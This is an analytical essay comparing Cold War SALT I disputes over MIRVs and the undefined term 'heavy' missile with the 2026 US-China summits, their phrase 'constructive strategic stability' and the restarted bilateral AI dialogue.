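The American proposal would have barred the Soviet Union from testing a MIRV but let the United States keep manufacturing one it had already tested. If the agreement had collapsed, the Americans would have had a stockpile ready to install. The proposal would also have required the Soviets to let inspectors into their missile sites, and they considered this too intrusive.

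The Soviet proposal to ban production and deployment, but not testing, reversed the advantage. Soviet engineers could have tested until they caught up, and the United States would have had to trust that Soviet factories and silos contained nothing forbidden. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), a document attributed to Kissinger's office, defends the American offer to ban testing and deployment as covering "the most verifiable activities". It then objects that the Soviets wanted to ban production and deployment, which were "essentially unverifiable". The document therefore describes deployment as both verifiable and unverifiable.

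Several American advisers thought inspection was unnecessary. John McCloy, who chaired the president's advisory committee on arms control, told Nixon in May 1970 that American intelligence could safely monitor a ban without it. Kissinger's scientific advisers agreed. In June, McCloy complained that the official offer left the government open to the charge that it had been unreasonable.

The Pentagon disputed the State Department's judgment that Soviet tests of multiple warheads were still at an early stage. If the Soviets had already learned most of what they needed, a test ban would not have stopped them from installing MIRVs secretly. MIRVs were also the insurance against Soviet missile defences, and the Pentagon doubted that it could detect a hidden expansion of those defences. For this reason Laird, who had accepted in June 1969 that a ban was in the American interest, changed his mind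 by September.

Smith did not take the Soviet reaction in Vienna as final. In *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation*, his 6 May report to Nixon, Smith (1970) attributed the harsh Soviet criticism to a standard bargaining ploy and anger over the American invasion of Cambodia. He thought Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet delegate, might be partly right that Moscow was still unsure of American intentions, and said the Americans were just as unsure of Soviet ones. Two weeks later he asked for more freedom to explore changes to the American position, according to the notes in the State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*. After the United States completed its MIRV tests that summer, the Soviets would not consider a ban on flight tests alone.

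The dispute over a MIRV ban was mostly a conflict of interests. The two governments meant the same thing by a ban, and their factual disagreement over verification was real but probably secondary. Each offered to ban the activities in which it was ahead or which it could most easily check, and left itself free to do what it most needed.

### Who missed the chance

Kieninger calls the outcome the "MIRV mistake". He argues that Nixon and Kissinger wanted to recover American superiority but needed to satisfy a Congress that favoured a ban, so they designed an offer that the Soviets would reject. His best evidence is Nixon's remark to Kissinger in October 1969 that MIRVs were the only issue "we really want to hold the line on". Garrity and Mahan record that, before December 1970, Nixon and Kissinger had rejected a complete ban on MIRV testing and deployment.

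The inspection demand by itself is weaker evidence than Kieninger suggests. The Joint Chiefs had asked for inspections in 1967, under Johnson, so Nixon and Kissinger did not invent the condition in 1970 to sink the talks. But they kept it after their own experts had told them it was unnecessary, which does look like a choice to fail.

Kissinger gave a different account in his 1983 Time essay, *A New Approach to Arms Control*. By then he agreed that MIRVs had brought back the danger of surprise attack and "doomed the SALT approach". He pointed out that Johnson had started the programme, and said the Nixon administration continued it partly because it was the only funded offensive programme that could counter the Soviet build-up, and partly because officials doubted that Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten American silos. He also said that the Soviets had "ignored our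 hints" to open the subject of a ban.

Kissinger's remark about hints does not fit the record well. Smith suggested that the Soviets were silent at Helsinki because they may have expected Congress and the public to force the Americans to raise the issue. In Vienna the Soviets answered the American offer with a counterproposal whose terms, according to the 1972 briefing notes, rejected the American limits. Kissinger may have been thinking of private conversations with Dobrynin, but by April 1970 the two sides were discussing the subject openly.

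His point about accuracy is stronger, given what the Joint Chiefs were still saying in 1972. But the American arms control agency had warned in June 1969 that the Soviets could put eight warheads on each SS-9 by 1978. Four hundred SS-9s would then carry 3,200 warheads, about three for every American intercontinental missile. That same month the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) detected early signs of a Soviet MIRV programme, which Kissinger called a "massive problem" for his effort to prevent a ban.

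Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought more carefully about the implications of a world with MIRVs. Krepon does not believe him. He argues that everyone involved understood the consequences, and that hard-liners in both capitals designed proposals that would avoid a ban.

Kieninger grants that nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted a better offer. *In defense of silo based ICBMs* (2021) describes a July 1969 session of the Soviet Defence Council that confirmed a strategy of riding out an attack and then retaliating, and set the direction for a new generation of missiles with several warheads each. The article argues that these warheads are not evidence of a plan to attack American silos. A country that expects to lose most of its missiles before it fires has good reason to load several warheads on the survivors, which is close to what Laird said about American MIRVs.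 It also has good reason to refuse a ban on doing so.

William Hyland, a close aide to Kissinger, thought that refusing a MIRV ban was the key decision in SALT I and that it damaged American security. He still doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have forced a ban and tight ABM limits on the Pentagon and then persuaded the Soviets to agree. That seems about right. The American offer was not a serious attempt, but a serious one might also have failed. Its chances would have been better in mid-1969 than a year later.

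The American lead in MIRVs did not last. The Soviets began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deploying them in 1974, and then added about 500 warheads a year to their intercontinental missiles. In May 1973 Kissinger had asked Brezhnev to freeze tests of land-based Soviet MIRVs while the United States kept its own, and Brezhnev had flatly refused. That August Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". In January 1993 George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II, which banned MIRVs on land-based intercontinental missiles, but Russia abandoned it in June 2002, the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty.

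### The missing definition of "heavy"

The Interim Agreement gave the Soviet Union more launchers because the United States had more warheads and better technology. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the Soviet intercontinental force grew from about 1,000 to about 1,500 missiles during the talks. American negotiators accepted the larger Soviet number, but they did not want the Soviets to fill all those silos with missiles as large as the SS-9, because larger missiles can carry more warheads and they expected the Soviets to develop MIRVs eventually.

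Article II of the *Interim Agreement* (1972) therefore barred both sides from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones. The agreement did not define either term. The two sides did agree that silos would not grow "significantly" during modernization. Smith said this meant no more than 10 to 15%, and Semenov replied that the Soviets understood it the same way.

The two sides could not agree on what counted as a heavy missile. The Americans wanted to define it by volume. The Soviets insisted throughout that the agreement did not need a definition, and they rejected the American one. By 23 May 1972, three days before the signing, the American delegation had given up on an agreed definition and drafted its own statement, which is quoted in the notes to *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation* (Smith, 1972). In the draft, the United States said that it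 would treat as heavy any missile with a volume "significantly greater" than that of the largest light missile then in service on either side, and that it expected the Soviets to take this into account.

The largest light missile at the time was the Soviet SS-11, at 69 cubic metres. In early 1975 the Americans established that the Soviets were replacing it with the SS-19, at about 100 cubic metres. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a Heritage Foundation report highly critical of Moscow, describes the resulting charge that the Soviets were putting heavy missiles in light silos, since the SS-19 was plainly heavy under the American definition.

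American intelligence did not find that the silos had grown by more than the agreed 10 to 15%. That limit was looser than it sounded. The volume of a cylinder depends on its length and on the square of its diameter, so a silo that is 15% longer holds 15% more, one that is 15% wider holds 32% more, and one that is both holds 52% more. Applying these increases to the SS-11 gives missiles of roughly 79, 91 and 105 cubic metres. Paul Nitze, a member of the American delegation, insisted that the two sides had meant an increase in one dimension only, but the text of the understanding does not mention this. (The comparison is rough, because missiles do not fill their silos and engineers can use the spare room.)

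In February 1978 the State Department told the Senate that the SS-19 did not violate the agreement. Colin Gray, a defence analyst and critic of SALT quoted by the Heritage Foundation, likewise wrote that the Soviets were violating only a unilateral American understanding of what a light missile was.

The Americans replaced the word "heavy" with a description based on volume, which the Soviets understood but refused, so the dispute does not seem to have been about wording. The Soviets very likely refused because the SS-19, which they called the UR-100N, was among the missiles whose development the Defence Council had started in 1969. The Heritage Foundation similarly blames the agreement's ambiguities in general on Soviet plans for weapons under development.

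American negotiators had also protected their own programme. Kissinger's office noted with satisfaction that the agreement interrupted Soviet programmes and did not affect MIRVs. Each side had avoided limits on the weapon it most wanted, the Americans openly and the Soviets by leaving "heavy" undefined.

Among the critics, the Heritage Foundation made a better argument than the legal one when it held that a rival's willingness to exploit every gap in a text is evidence about its attitude, whether or not it breaks a rule. The SS-19 did show that Moscow valued a bigger missile more than American goodwill. But the Soviets had already shown this in May 1972 by refusing the American definition of a heavy missile, and Nixon signed anyway.

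### What a unilateral statement does

The "heavy missile" statement was one of several that the two delegations attached to the agreements. On 17 May 1972 Semenov declared that if America's NATO allies built more missile submarines, the Soviet Union would have the right to a corresponding increase. Smith replied that the United States did not accept this reasoning. Both men repeated their statements on the day of the signing.

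Critics of the SS-19 rarely discussed this exchange. If an American statement could bind the Soviet Union even though Moscow had rejected it, the same rule would apply to Soviet statements that Washington had rejected, and no American official would have agreed to that.

The Americans did not always follow through on their own statements either. On 9 May Smith had announced that the United States could have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty if the two sides did not reach a more complete agreement on offensive weapons within five years. The five years passed without such an agreement, and the United States stayed in the treaty for another quarter of a century. The delegation had also said that deploying mobile land-based missiles during the freeze would be inconsistent with its objectives. By 1978, the Heritage Foundation noted, American strategists were becoming interested in mobile missiles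 themselves.

Such unilateral statements were still useful for warning the other side what would cause trouble. The administration could also use them to reassure Congress, which it had promised to inform of its position on withdrawal. In the terms of costly signalling, they might have tied the speaker's own hands if breaking them had had consequences, but they could not bind anyone else. The "heavy missile" statement seems to have done some harm, because Americans who read the published documents could believe that the Soviets had accepted a limit.

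### The Standing Consultative Commission

Article XIII of the ABM Treaty created a place to take complaints, the Standing Consultative Commission, which the Interim Agreement also used. In this joint body of American and Soviet officials, either government could question the other's compliance, volunteer information, work out procedures for dismantling weapons and discuss amendments. The commission met in private, which made it easier for a government to explain itself or admit a fault.

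The commission worked well in a 1976 case. The Soviets were allowed to add submarine missiles only if they dismantled old launchers, and they had fallen behind on 41 of them. They admitted the delay in the commission before the Americans could raise it, promised to finish by 1 June, and accepted an American demand that no more missile submarines begin sea trials until then. The State Department reported that they kept both promises, with minor discrepancies in procedure. Both sides knew what the rule required, and each could check the result by satellite.

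Some questions took longer to resolve. In 1973 the United States spotted about 150 new Soviet silos of a different design, which would have been a gross violation if they held missiles. The Soviets said they were launch control centres. After further discussions in 1975 and 1976 and a review of its intelligence, the United States accepted the explanation in early 1977.

The commission could act only if both sides agreed. It had no neutral members, could not outvote either government and could not impose penalties. If one side thought the other was cheating and was not satisfied with the explanation, it could only protest, build more weapons or withdraw.

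The commission was also limited in dealing with the SS-19, because it could help the two governments apply only rules they shared, and they had none about missile size. By the State Department's account, the Americans raised the SS-19 to stress how much the distinction between light and heavy missiles mattered for the next treaty. The two governments finally defined "heavy" in SALT II, signed in 1979, by a missile's launch weight and payload weight. They set the threshold at the SS-19, the heaviest light missile then deployed.

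## "Constructive strategic stability" at the Beijing summit of May 2026

In Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". By 17 May both governments had published readouts (their own accounts of the meeting). Both readouts use the phrase, but only the Chinese one defines it. By comparison, the United States and the Soviet Union took seven years to agree on what a "heavy" missile was.

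### The two readouts

The American text is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). The main Chinese texts, both from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, are *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) and, from the next day, *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
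|---|---|---|
| Basis of the relationship | "Fairness and reciprocity" | Cooperation, limited competition, manageable differences, "expectable peace" |
| Time horizon | None | "The next three years and beyond" |
| Taiwan | Not mentioned | The most important issue between the two countries |
| Trade | 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm goods, action on rare earths | "Generally balanced and positive outcomes", no purchase figures |
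| Iran | Must not have a nuclear weapon | Should settle its differences with the United States through talks |
| AI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The White House called two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, the "cornerstone" of the agreement. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, considered the phrase "constructive strategic stability" the most important political result.

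The words "fairness and reciprocity" came from Washington. The Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026) notes that they are absent from the Chinese accounts of the May summit. In his National Security Strategy of December 2025, Trump had already promised to rebalance economic relations with China by "prioritizing reciprocity and fairness", so the American addition was probably about trade. The White House did not explain what it meant by "strategic stability".

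Xi's definition has four parts. Wang took them one by one, beginning with the words "This is how China understands it":

- Cooperation is the mainstay: neither economy can cut the other out, or prosper without it.
- Competition stays within proper limits: the two countries compete fairly, by the rules, and one side's gain need not be the other's loss.
- Differences are manageable: both governments keep their policies steady and honour their word, so that relations stop behaving "like a roller coaster".
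- Peace is expectable: neither side accepts conflict or war, and both respect certain "bottom line" conditions.

Those conditions matter most politically. Both sides must abide by the three US-China joint communiqués of 1972, 1979 and 1982, and respect each other's social systems and development paths, core interests, and right to development. In the communiqués, the United States acknowledged the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. In the 1982 communiqué, it also said it intended to reduce arms sales to the island gradually.

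China had set most of these conditions before. Han and Yang reported for the state news agency Xinhua that Xi told President Joe Biden in Lima in November 2024 that China had four red lines: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and system, and its right to development. Xi called them the most important guardrails of the relationship. Three of the four are also in Wang's list.

The official English versions also differ in wording. The foreign ministry uses "competition within proper limits", while *China, U.S. Set Out New Vision for Ties* (2026), in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, uses "moderate competition". "Moderate" could be advice to both sides, but "proper limits" leaves open who sets them. Clarke (2026) thinks Beijing does, and calls the formula a new Chinese framework for defining them.

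Wang's explanation, like the American statement on heavy missiles in 1972, is one side's reading of a shared text and cannot bind the other. But the Soviets openly refused the American definition, whereas the White House neither accepted nor rejected Wang's in its fact sheet. That makes it easier for China to claim later that the Americans knew what they were agreeing to.

### Who proposed it, and the names that came before

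Most accounts attribute the phrase "constructive strategic stability" to China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that Trump had unexpectedly accepted China's framework. Da Wei, who directs a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, said the United States had never before agreed to a Chinese concept for relations between the two countries (Rust 2026, *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations*, Union of Concerned Scientists).

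Wu Xinbo, who directs the Center for American Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, gives a different account. Wu (2026), in *Sino-US relations after Xi-Trump summit*, writes that the American side suggested "strategic stability" during preparations for the visit and that the Chinese side added "constructive". This is consistent with DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, where the sociologist Junmin Wang writes that the US government had adopted the term "strategic stability" in February 2026. Most likely, "strategic stability" came from Washington, and "constructive" and the definition came from Beijing.

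The Chinese Communist Party governs partly through fixed phrases, known as *tifa*, which officials repeat word for word, and it has used a series of them for the United States. Nye, in *Beijing Redefines Stability as Non-Interference*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, traces the main ones:

| Year | Label | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | "Constructive strategic partnership" | Joint statement during President Jiang Zemin's US visit |
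| Early 2000s | "Constructive cooperative relationship" | After the US bombing of China's Belgrade embassy (1999) and a mid-air collision (2001) |
| 2009 | "Positive, cooperative, and comprehensive relationship" | Joint statement under President Hu Jintao |
| 2011 | "Cooperative partnership" | Hu's state visit |
| 2013 | "New type of major-country relations" | Xi's proposal, which Washington never endorsed |
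| 2023 | Mutual respect, peaceful coexistence, win-win cooperation | San Francisco summit |
| 2026 | "Constructive relationship of strategic stability" | Beijing summit |

The United States had already agreed to shared labels in joint statements in 1997, 2009 and 2011, which weakens Da Wei's claim that this was the first time it accepted a Chinese concept. The claim holds only if none of those labels counts as Chinese. The summit was still the first time the United States accepted a label under Xi, after it refused the one he pressed for in 2013.

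Nye sees the 2026 formula as a downgrade, concluding from earlier cases that China uses the words "constructive" and "stable" for strained relationships. China and the European Union spoke in 1998 of a "long-term, stable, and constructive partnership", and the adjectives disappeared as relations improved. Xi told Japan's prime minister in October 2025 that he wanted a "constructive and stable" relationship, a week before the two governments fell out over Taiwan. Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, but the conclusion is plausible.

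His claim that this is the first formula to drop partnership and cooperation as its lead idea is less convincing, because the 2013 label mentioned neither and Xi's 2026 definition begins with cooperation.

Rust points to a change in the other direction. In 2023 Xi told the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, that great-power competition "does not accord with the times", but he now speaks of keeping competition within limits. The change is smaller than it looks, because the scholar Diao Daming still wrote in People's Daily, the party's newspaper, days after the summit that strategic competition ran against the trend of history. Chinese officials will now discuss the rules of competition, but they still reject competition as a description of the whole relationship.

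### How the phrase differs from the arms-control term

In an interview translated in *The Deal Beijing Offered Trump* (Tracking People's Daily), Wu described Cold War stability as "If you dare to strike me, I can destroy you". He called this negative stability because each side held back only out of fear. Constructive strategic stability is supposed to rest on cooperation.

A relationship can be stable in one sense but not the other. Two countries with undetectable missile submarines and no trade or diplomacy would be stable in the arms-control sense but would fail the first part of Xi's definition. Two countries with flourishing trade and friendly summits might satisfy much of his definition even if one was building missile defenses that threatened the other's ability to retaliate.

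China still uses the older meaning when it fits the subject. Five days after the Trump summit, Xi hosted the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, and the two condemned Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence system, as a threat to global stability, according to Asia Society's *China 5*. McNamara made a similar argument about missile shields to Johnson in 1966. Rust adds that China has long wanted the United States to accept mutual vulnerability. The May phrase does not include that acceptance. Rust hopes it might lead to it, though he concedes that a year earlier it would have been hard to imagine this administration considering the idea.

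Neither government mentioned AI in its main account of the May summit, so the link between AI and "constructive strategic stability" comes from Chinese commentators. Shen Yi, also of Fudan University, made it most explicitly in an interview that Tracking People's Daily translated. He argued that since the Cold War, threats to strategic stability have grown to include cyber operations, hypersonic weapons, AI, economic sanctions and "technological blockades". Between China and the United States, he said, the term also covers the boundaries of economic and technological competition.

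Shen therefore treats AI both as a technology that could change the military balance and as an industry that other countries might try to hold back. An American official might defend a limit on China's access to AI technology as stabilizing because it slows a dangerous military capability, but under Shen's second meaning the same limit is destabilizing, whatever its military effect.

Other Chinese writers made the second point without naming AI. A People's Daily commentary by Zhong Sheng, a pen name the paper uses for foreign affairs, argued that no country should seek a competitive advantage by "tying the hands and feet of others". Shen said that the United States could not talk about stability while stretching the idea of national security in technology. Both plainly meant American technology restrictions. Wu was more relaxed and expected Chinese progress to push Washington into loosening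 the restrictions, because American companies would otherwise lose the Chinese market.

### Ambiguity, trap or first step

Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations calls "constructive strategic stability" a "mutually useful ambiguity". Liu writes in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* that Washington advertised deals after the summit, while Beijing advertised a doctrine. Trump could show voters aircraft orders before the midterm elections, and Xi could show that an American president had accepted his description of the relationship. Each could do this only because neither insisted on a common definition.

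That describes the bargain well, but the ambiguity was mostly American. Anyone who read Wang's briefing knew on 15 May what China meant.

Nye and the German Marshall Fund, in *Beijing Wrote the Script*, think the phrase "constructive strategic stability" is a way to assign blame. If stability means that each side keeps out of the other's affairs, Beijing can present the next American tariff, export control or arms sale to Taiwan as Washington breaking its word. The German Marshall Fund expects threats and retaliation to accompany such complaints, so the phrase might make relations less stable.

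The fund also guesses that the White House took the phrase for diplomatic boilerplate. This is doubtful if Wu is right that the Americans proposed half of it. Someone in Washington also cared enough about the wording to add a condition from the National Security Strategy. Still, the White House may have underestimated how much China would build on the phrase.

The larger weakness of this argument is that China did not need a new phrase to blame the United States. Xi had already told Biden in Lima that neither country should deprive the other of its legitimate right to development in order to stay ahead. The new phrase lets Chinese officials add that Trump agreed to it, which may impress third countries but is unlikely to hurt him much at home. In costly-signalling terms, the phrase was cheap talk when Trump accepted it, and it constrains him only if somebody punishes him for acting against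 it.

Washington could use the formula in the same way. Wang's definition calls for steady policies and fair competition under rules, and an American official could quote it the next time China restricts rare earth exports. Before the September summit, the conservative Heritage Foundation proposed more bluntly, in *Xi Comes to Washington*, that the United States define stability as the absence of coercive Chinese behaviour.

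Some analysts attribute the phrase to China's wish for time. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a Chinese government that faces economic trouble at home and hopes to prevent new tariffs and export controls. Wu gives a similar explanation from the Chinese side, saying that a stable period "wins time and space for our development", which he thinks would be good for both countries. An American who expects China to use that time to catch up in AI could accept this explanation and still oppose the policy.

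Da Wei and Rust are the most hopeful. They argue that the United States usually wants to settle particular disputes, while China wants to agree first on what kind of relationship the two have, and that the phrase "constructive strategic stability" may break this deadlock. Rust gives the example of crisis channels. American officials want them to stay open whatever else is happening, and complain that China shuts them down to protest about other matters. Chinese officials complain that the United States asks for guardrails and then provokes the crisis. If both accepted the same general framework, China might have less reason to close the channels in protest.

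An earlier label, the "constructive strategic partnership" of 1997, did not survive the embassy bombing and the aircraft collision, and China then chose a cooler name. Such labels seem to follow the state of the relationship more than they shape it, which counts against both the hopeful reading and the idea that a phrase gives Beijing much new power. Hong's (2026) more modest view in *Xi-Trump summit* seems about right. She expects people to use the phrase as a reference point for judging later acts, starting with Taiwan and including export controls and technology restrictions.

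### The Washington summit in September

American officials kept using the phrase. On 30 May, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth repeated it at the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual defence meeting in Singapore, and Nye notes that Chinese state media reported this with approval. Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese colonel, described the American statements as the first US recognition of China as a peer power.

In his May briefing, Wang had said that the two sides should add more substance to the new vision. When Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, they added the word "respect". The relationship would now rest on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's list of the summit's outcomes. China thereby accepted "fairness" and "reciprocity", the American terms that its own accounts had left out in May. Yew (2026), in *In Washington, Xi got the word he wanted*, describes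 the addition of "respect" as a key Chinese aim. It was probably not very hard to obtain, since the Pentagon had written in its National Defense Strategy in January that Trump wanted "respectful relations" with China. The White House left the word out of the title of its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

Wang then defined all three words, as Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) records:

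- Respect covers sovereignty, territorial integrity, each country's social system and development path, and core interests.
- Fairness means settling differences through consultation and "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage".
- Reciprocity means that neither country stands above the other or bullies it.

In the National Security Strategy, fairness and reciprocity had referred to rebalancing trade. The two governments now used more of the same words than in May, but they probably agreed no more on what the words meant. Replacing the words with full descriptions would not end the disagreement, because the United States would still want better terms of trade and freedom to compete, and China would still want American restraint over Taiwan and technology. The dispute is mainly about interests, and the shared vocabulary makes it harder to see.

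Taken literally, Wang's definition of fairness, a promise not to seek "unilateral absolute advantage", would rule out trying to win a decisive lead in AI. The White House website lists "Lead the World in AI" first among its top priorities. Wang did not apply the definition to AI himself. He said that the two presidents had discussed how their countries should use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other", and had agreed to make good use of their AI talks and work together to prevent misuse of the technology.

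The American account again left out Taiwan, as Focus Taiwan pointed out in *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks* (2026). ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the questions the leaders left unresolved.

In the official Chinese accounts of the two summits, no Chinese official calls a specific American AI measure a breach of the formula. Those accounts end in September, and a spokesperson could have made that complaint at a press briefing since then. Shen and Zhong Sheng came closest in May, but they objected to a type of policy without naming a particular rule. In September Wang asked only that the United States treat Chinese companies fairly.

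## The US-China AI dialogue, 2024 to 2026

By the time Xi left Washington in September 2026, American and Chinese delegations had met only twice for formal talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York a few days before his visit. In Geneva the Americans wanted to discuss the dangers of the technology, while the Chinese mostly wanted to discuss relations between the two countries. Two years later the governments had two names for the talks but still had not agreed on their purpose.

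### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi endorsed AI talks in November 2023, and delegations from the two countries met on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, both technology specialists, led the American side. The North America and Oceania department of China's foreign ministry led the Chinese side, with support from the science, planning, internet and industry agencies. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* points out that this department does not usually handle technical negotiations on AI.

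Afterwards, the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". But the Americans also said they had raised concerns about the "misuse" of AI, including by China. They gave no details, and Geopolitechs guesses they meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights. The Chinese said they had objected strongly to American restrictions on their AI industry, including export controls on chips. The talks produced no joint statement or joint project.

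Each complaint made sense given what its government thought the talks were for. Geopolitechs compares China's approach to its earlier climate talks with the United States, which were partly technical and partly meant to support the wider relationship. If AI talks are supposed to steady relations, the American policy that most damages relations in AI belongs on the agenda. The Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risks and hoped to keep it open even if the rest of the relationship deteriorated, so they saw complaints about chips as a distraction.

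*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) blames the mismatch between the delegations for letting the discussion drift into politics and trade. This is probably only partly right, because China chose diplomats to have a diplomatic conversation, and a team of Chinese engineers would have arrived with the same instructions about chips.

The two governments also disagreed about who should make the rules. China wanted the United Nations to play the central role. The Americans did not endorse this and preferred to talk about building "global consensus" rather than about rules or standards.

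*Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, called the results of the talks modest. Six months after the Geneva meeting, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department post behind it survived the change of US administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

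### The agreement of May 2026 and the two sets of aims

Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when they met in Beijing. A Chinese spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, confirmed the agreement on 19 May. The White House had still not formally announced it, and the American account came from television interviews. Asked on Fox News about guardrails, Trump said it was hard to propose them "when we are competing with each other", then said he wanted some.

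Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who would lead the American side, told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". He called the United States the "undisputed leader" and said the Chinese were "substantially behind us" but had a very advanced industry, so the two AI superpowers would start talking.

Bessent seems to have meant that a country in the lead is in a position to talk. A Chinese official could hear the remark as a warning, since rules written while one side is ahead tend to keep it ahead. Spiers saw this problem in 1970, when he predicted that Moscow would resist a ban on testing multiple warheads once the Americans had finished most of their tests.

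China wanted a broader conversation. Before the summit, its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called for a "race to the top" on safety and said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", according to the newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. In October, Wang Yi said the two countries should go beyond guarding against risks and discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", as Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports.

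Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security institute at Tsinghua University, calls Bessent's aim of keeping dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals the clearest opportunity for early cooperation (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). But the aim would restrict China more than the United States. Nearly all Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them, including terrorists and criminals. The leading American companies mostly sell access to models that they keep on their own computers. Taken literally, Bessent's aim would close China's main route to foreign users and leave the main American business model alone.

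MacCarthy and Schonander warn that China would see pressure on open models as a backdoor way to hold back its industry. They add that the United States does not restrict its own open models and encouraged them in its 2025 AI plan. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University similarly said during the May summit that AI security "should not become an all-purpose justification for securitizing civilian AI". She said China would accept mutual exchange on incidents and testing methods but would not let the United States define the risk assessments by itself.

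The disagreement depends partly on the factual question of how much more harm someone could do with an open-weight model than without one. If both governments thought the answer was "a great deal", China would have its own reasons to stop publishing its most capable models. Until then, the disagreement is mostly about interests, and each side can sincerely describe its position as the safe one.

### A first round inside the trade talks

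Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin. In the meantime, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the American frontier. People in Washington argued about whether Chinese companies had copied abilities from American models, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, which China's commerce ministry called "AI hegemonism". A Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's model Claude, and the Chinese company Alibaba banned Claude internally.

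Xiao thought this cycle could undermine the dialogue before it started. She asked both governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. She also criticised her own government for never setting out a public agenda, which left the Americans to propose most of the items.

Around the start of September, Chinese state television published two conditions for talking, which the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes. The first was to distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". The second was for the United States to prove that any rules also bind its own companies.

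The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, suggests that the Americans have mostly met the second condition. The US government had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its strongest models for weeks, and its framework for testing new models exempted Chinese open-weight ones. This assessment seems too generous, because Chinese state television had asked the United States to publish its rules and let outsiders audit the companies. The American framework was secret, so it could not reassure China much.

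Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng finally held the AI discussion in New York, during the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a commerce ministry spokesperson called it the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. Responsibility had therefore moved from security officials and diplomats to trade negotiators. This solved one problem with the Geneva talks, because the two officials leading the dialogue now had matching jobs and real authority.

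It may also have made it harder to keep AI safety apart from export controls, as MacCarthy and Schonander had urged both sides to do. Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. If the same two people discuss chips and incident warnings, either can trade concessions on one for concessions on the other.

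Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Trump showed much less interest in public. On the morning of 24 September he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", that this was "China's position also", and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Hours later, standing next to Trump, Xi said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

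Both governments had recently treated calls for caution as a trick to help the other side, though they cannot both be right about who gains. Trump had called fears of an AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Chinese officials and state-backed media had accused Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of "fearmongering" to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

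### One dialogue, two names

The White House announced the result late on 25 September, and China's State Council followed on the 26th.

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "Risks and benefits related to SI" | "Risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
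| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". If so, China did not adopt the term. The State Council used "AI" throughout, as did Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Perhaps the Chinese negotiators accepted Trump's term in English and kept their own, or perhaps the White House exaggerated.

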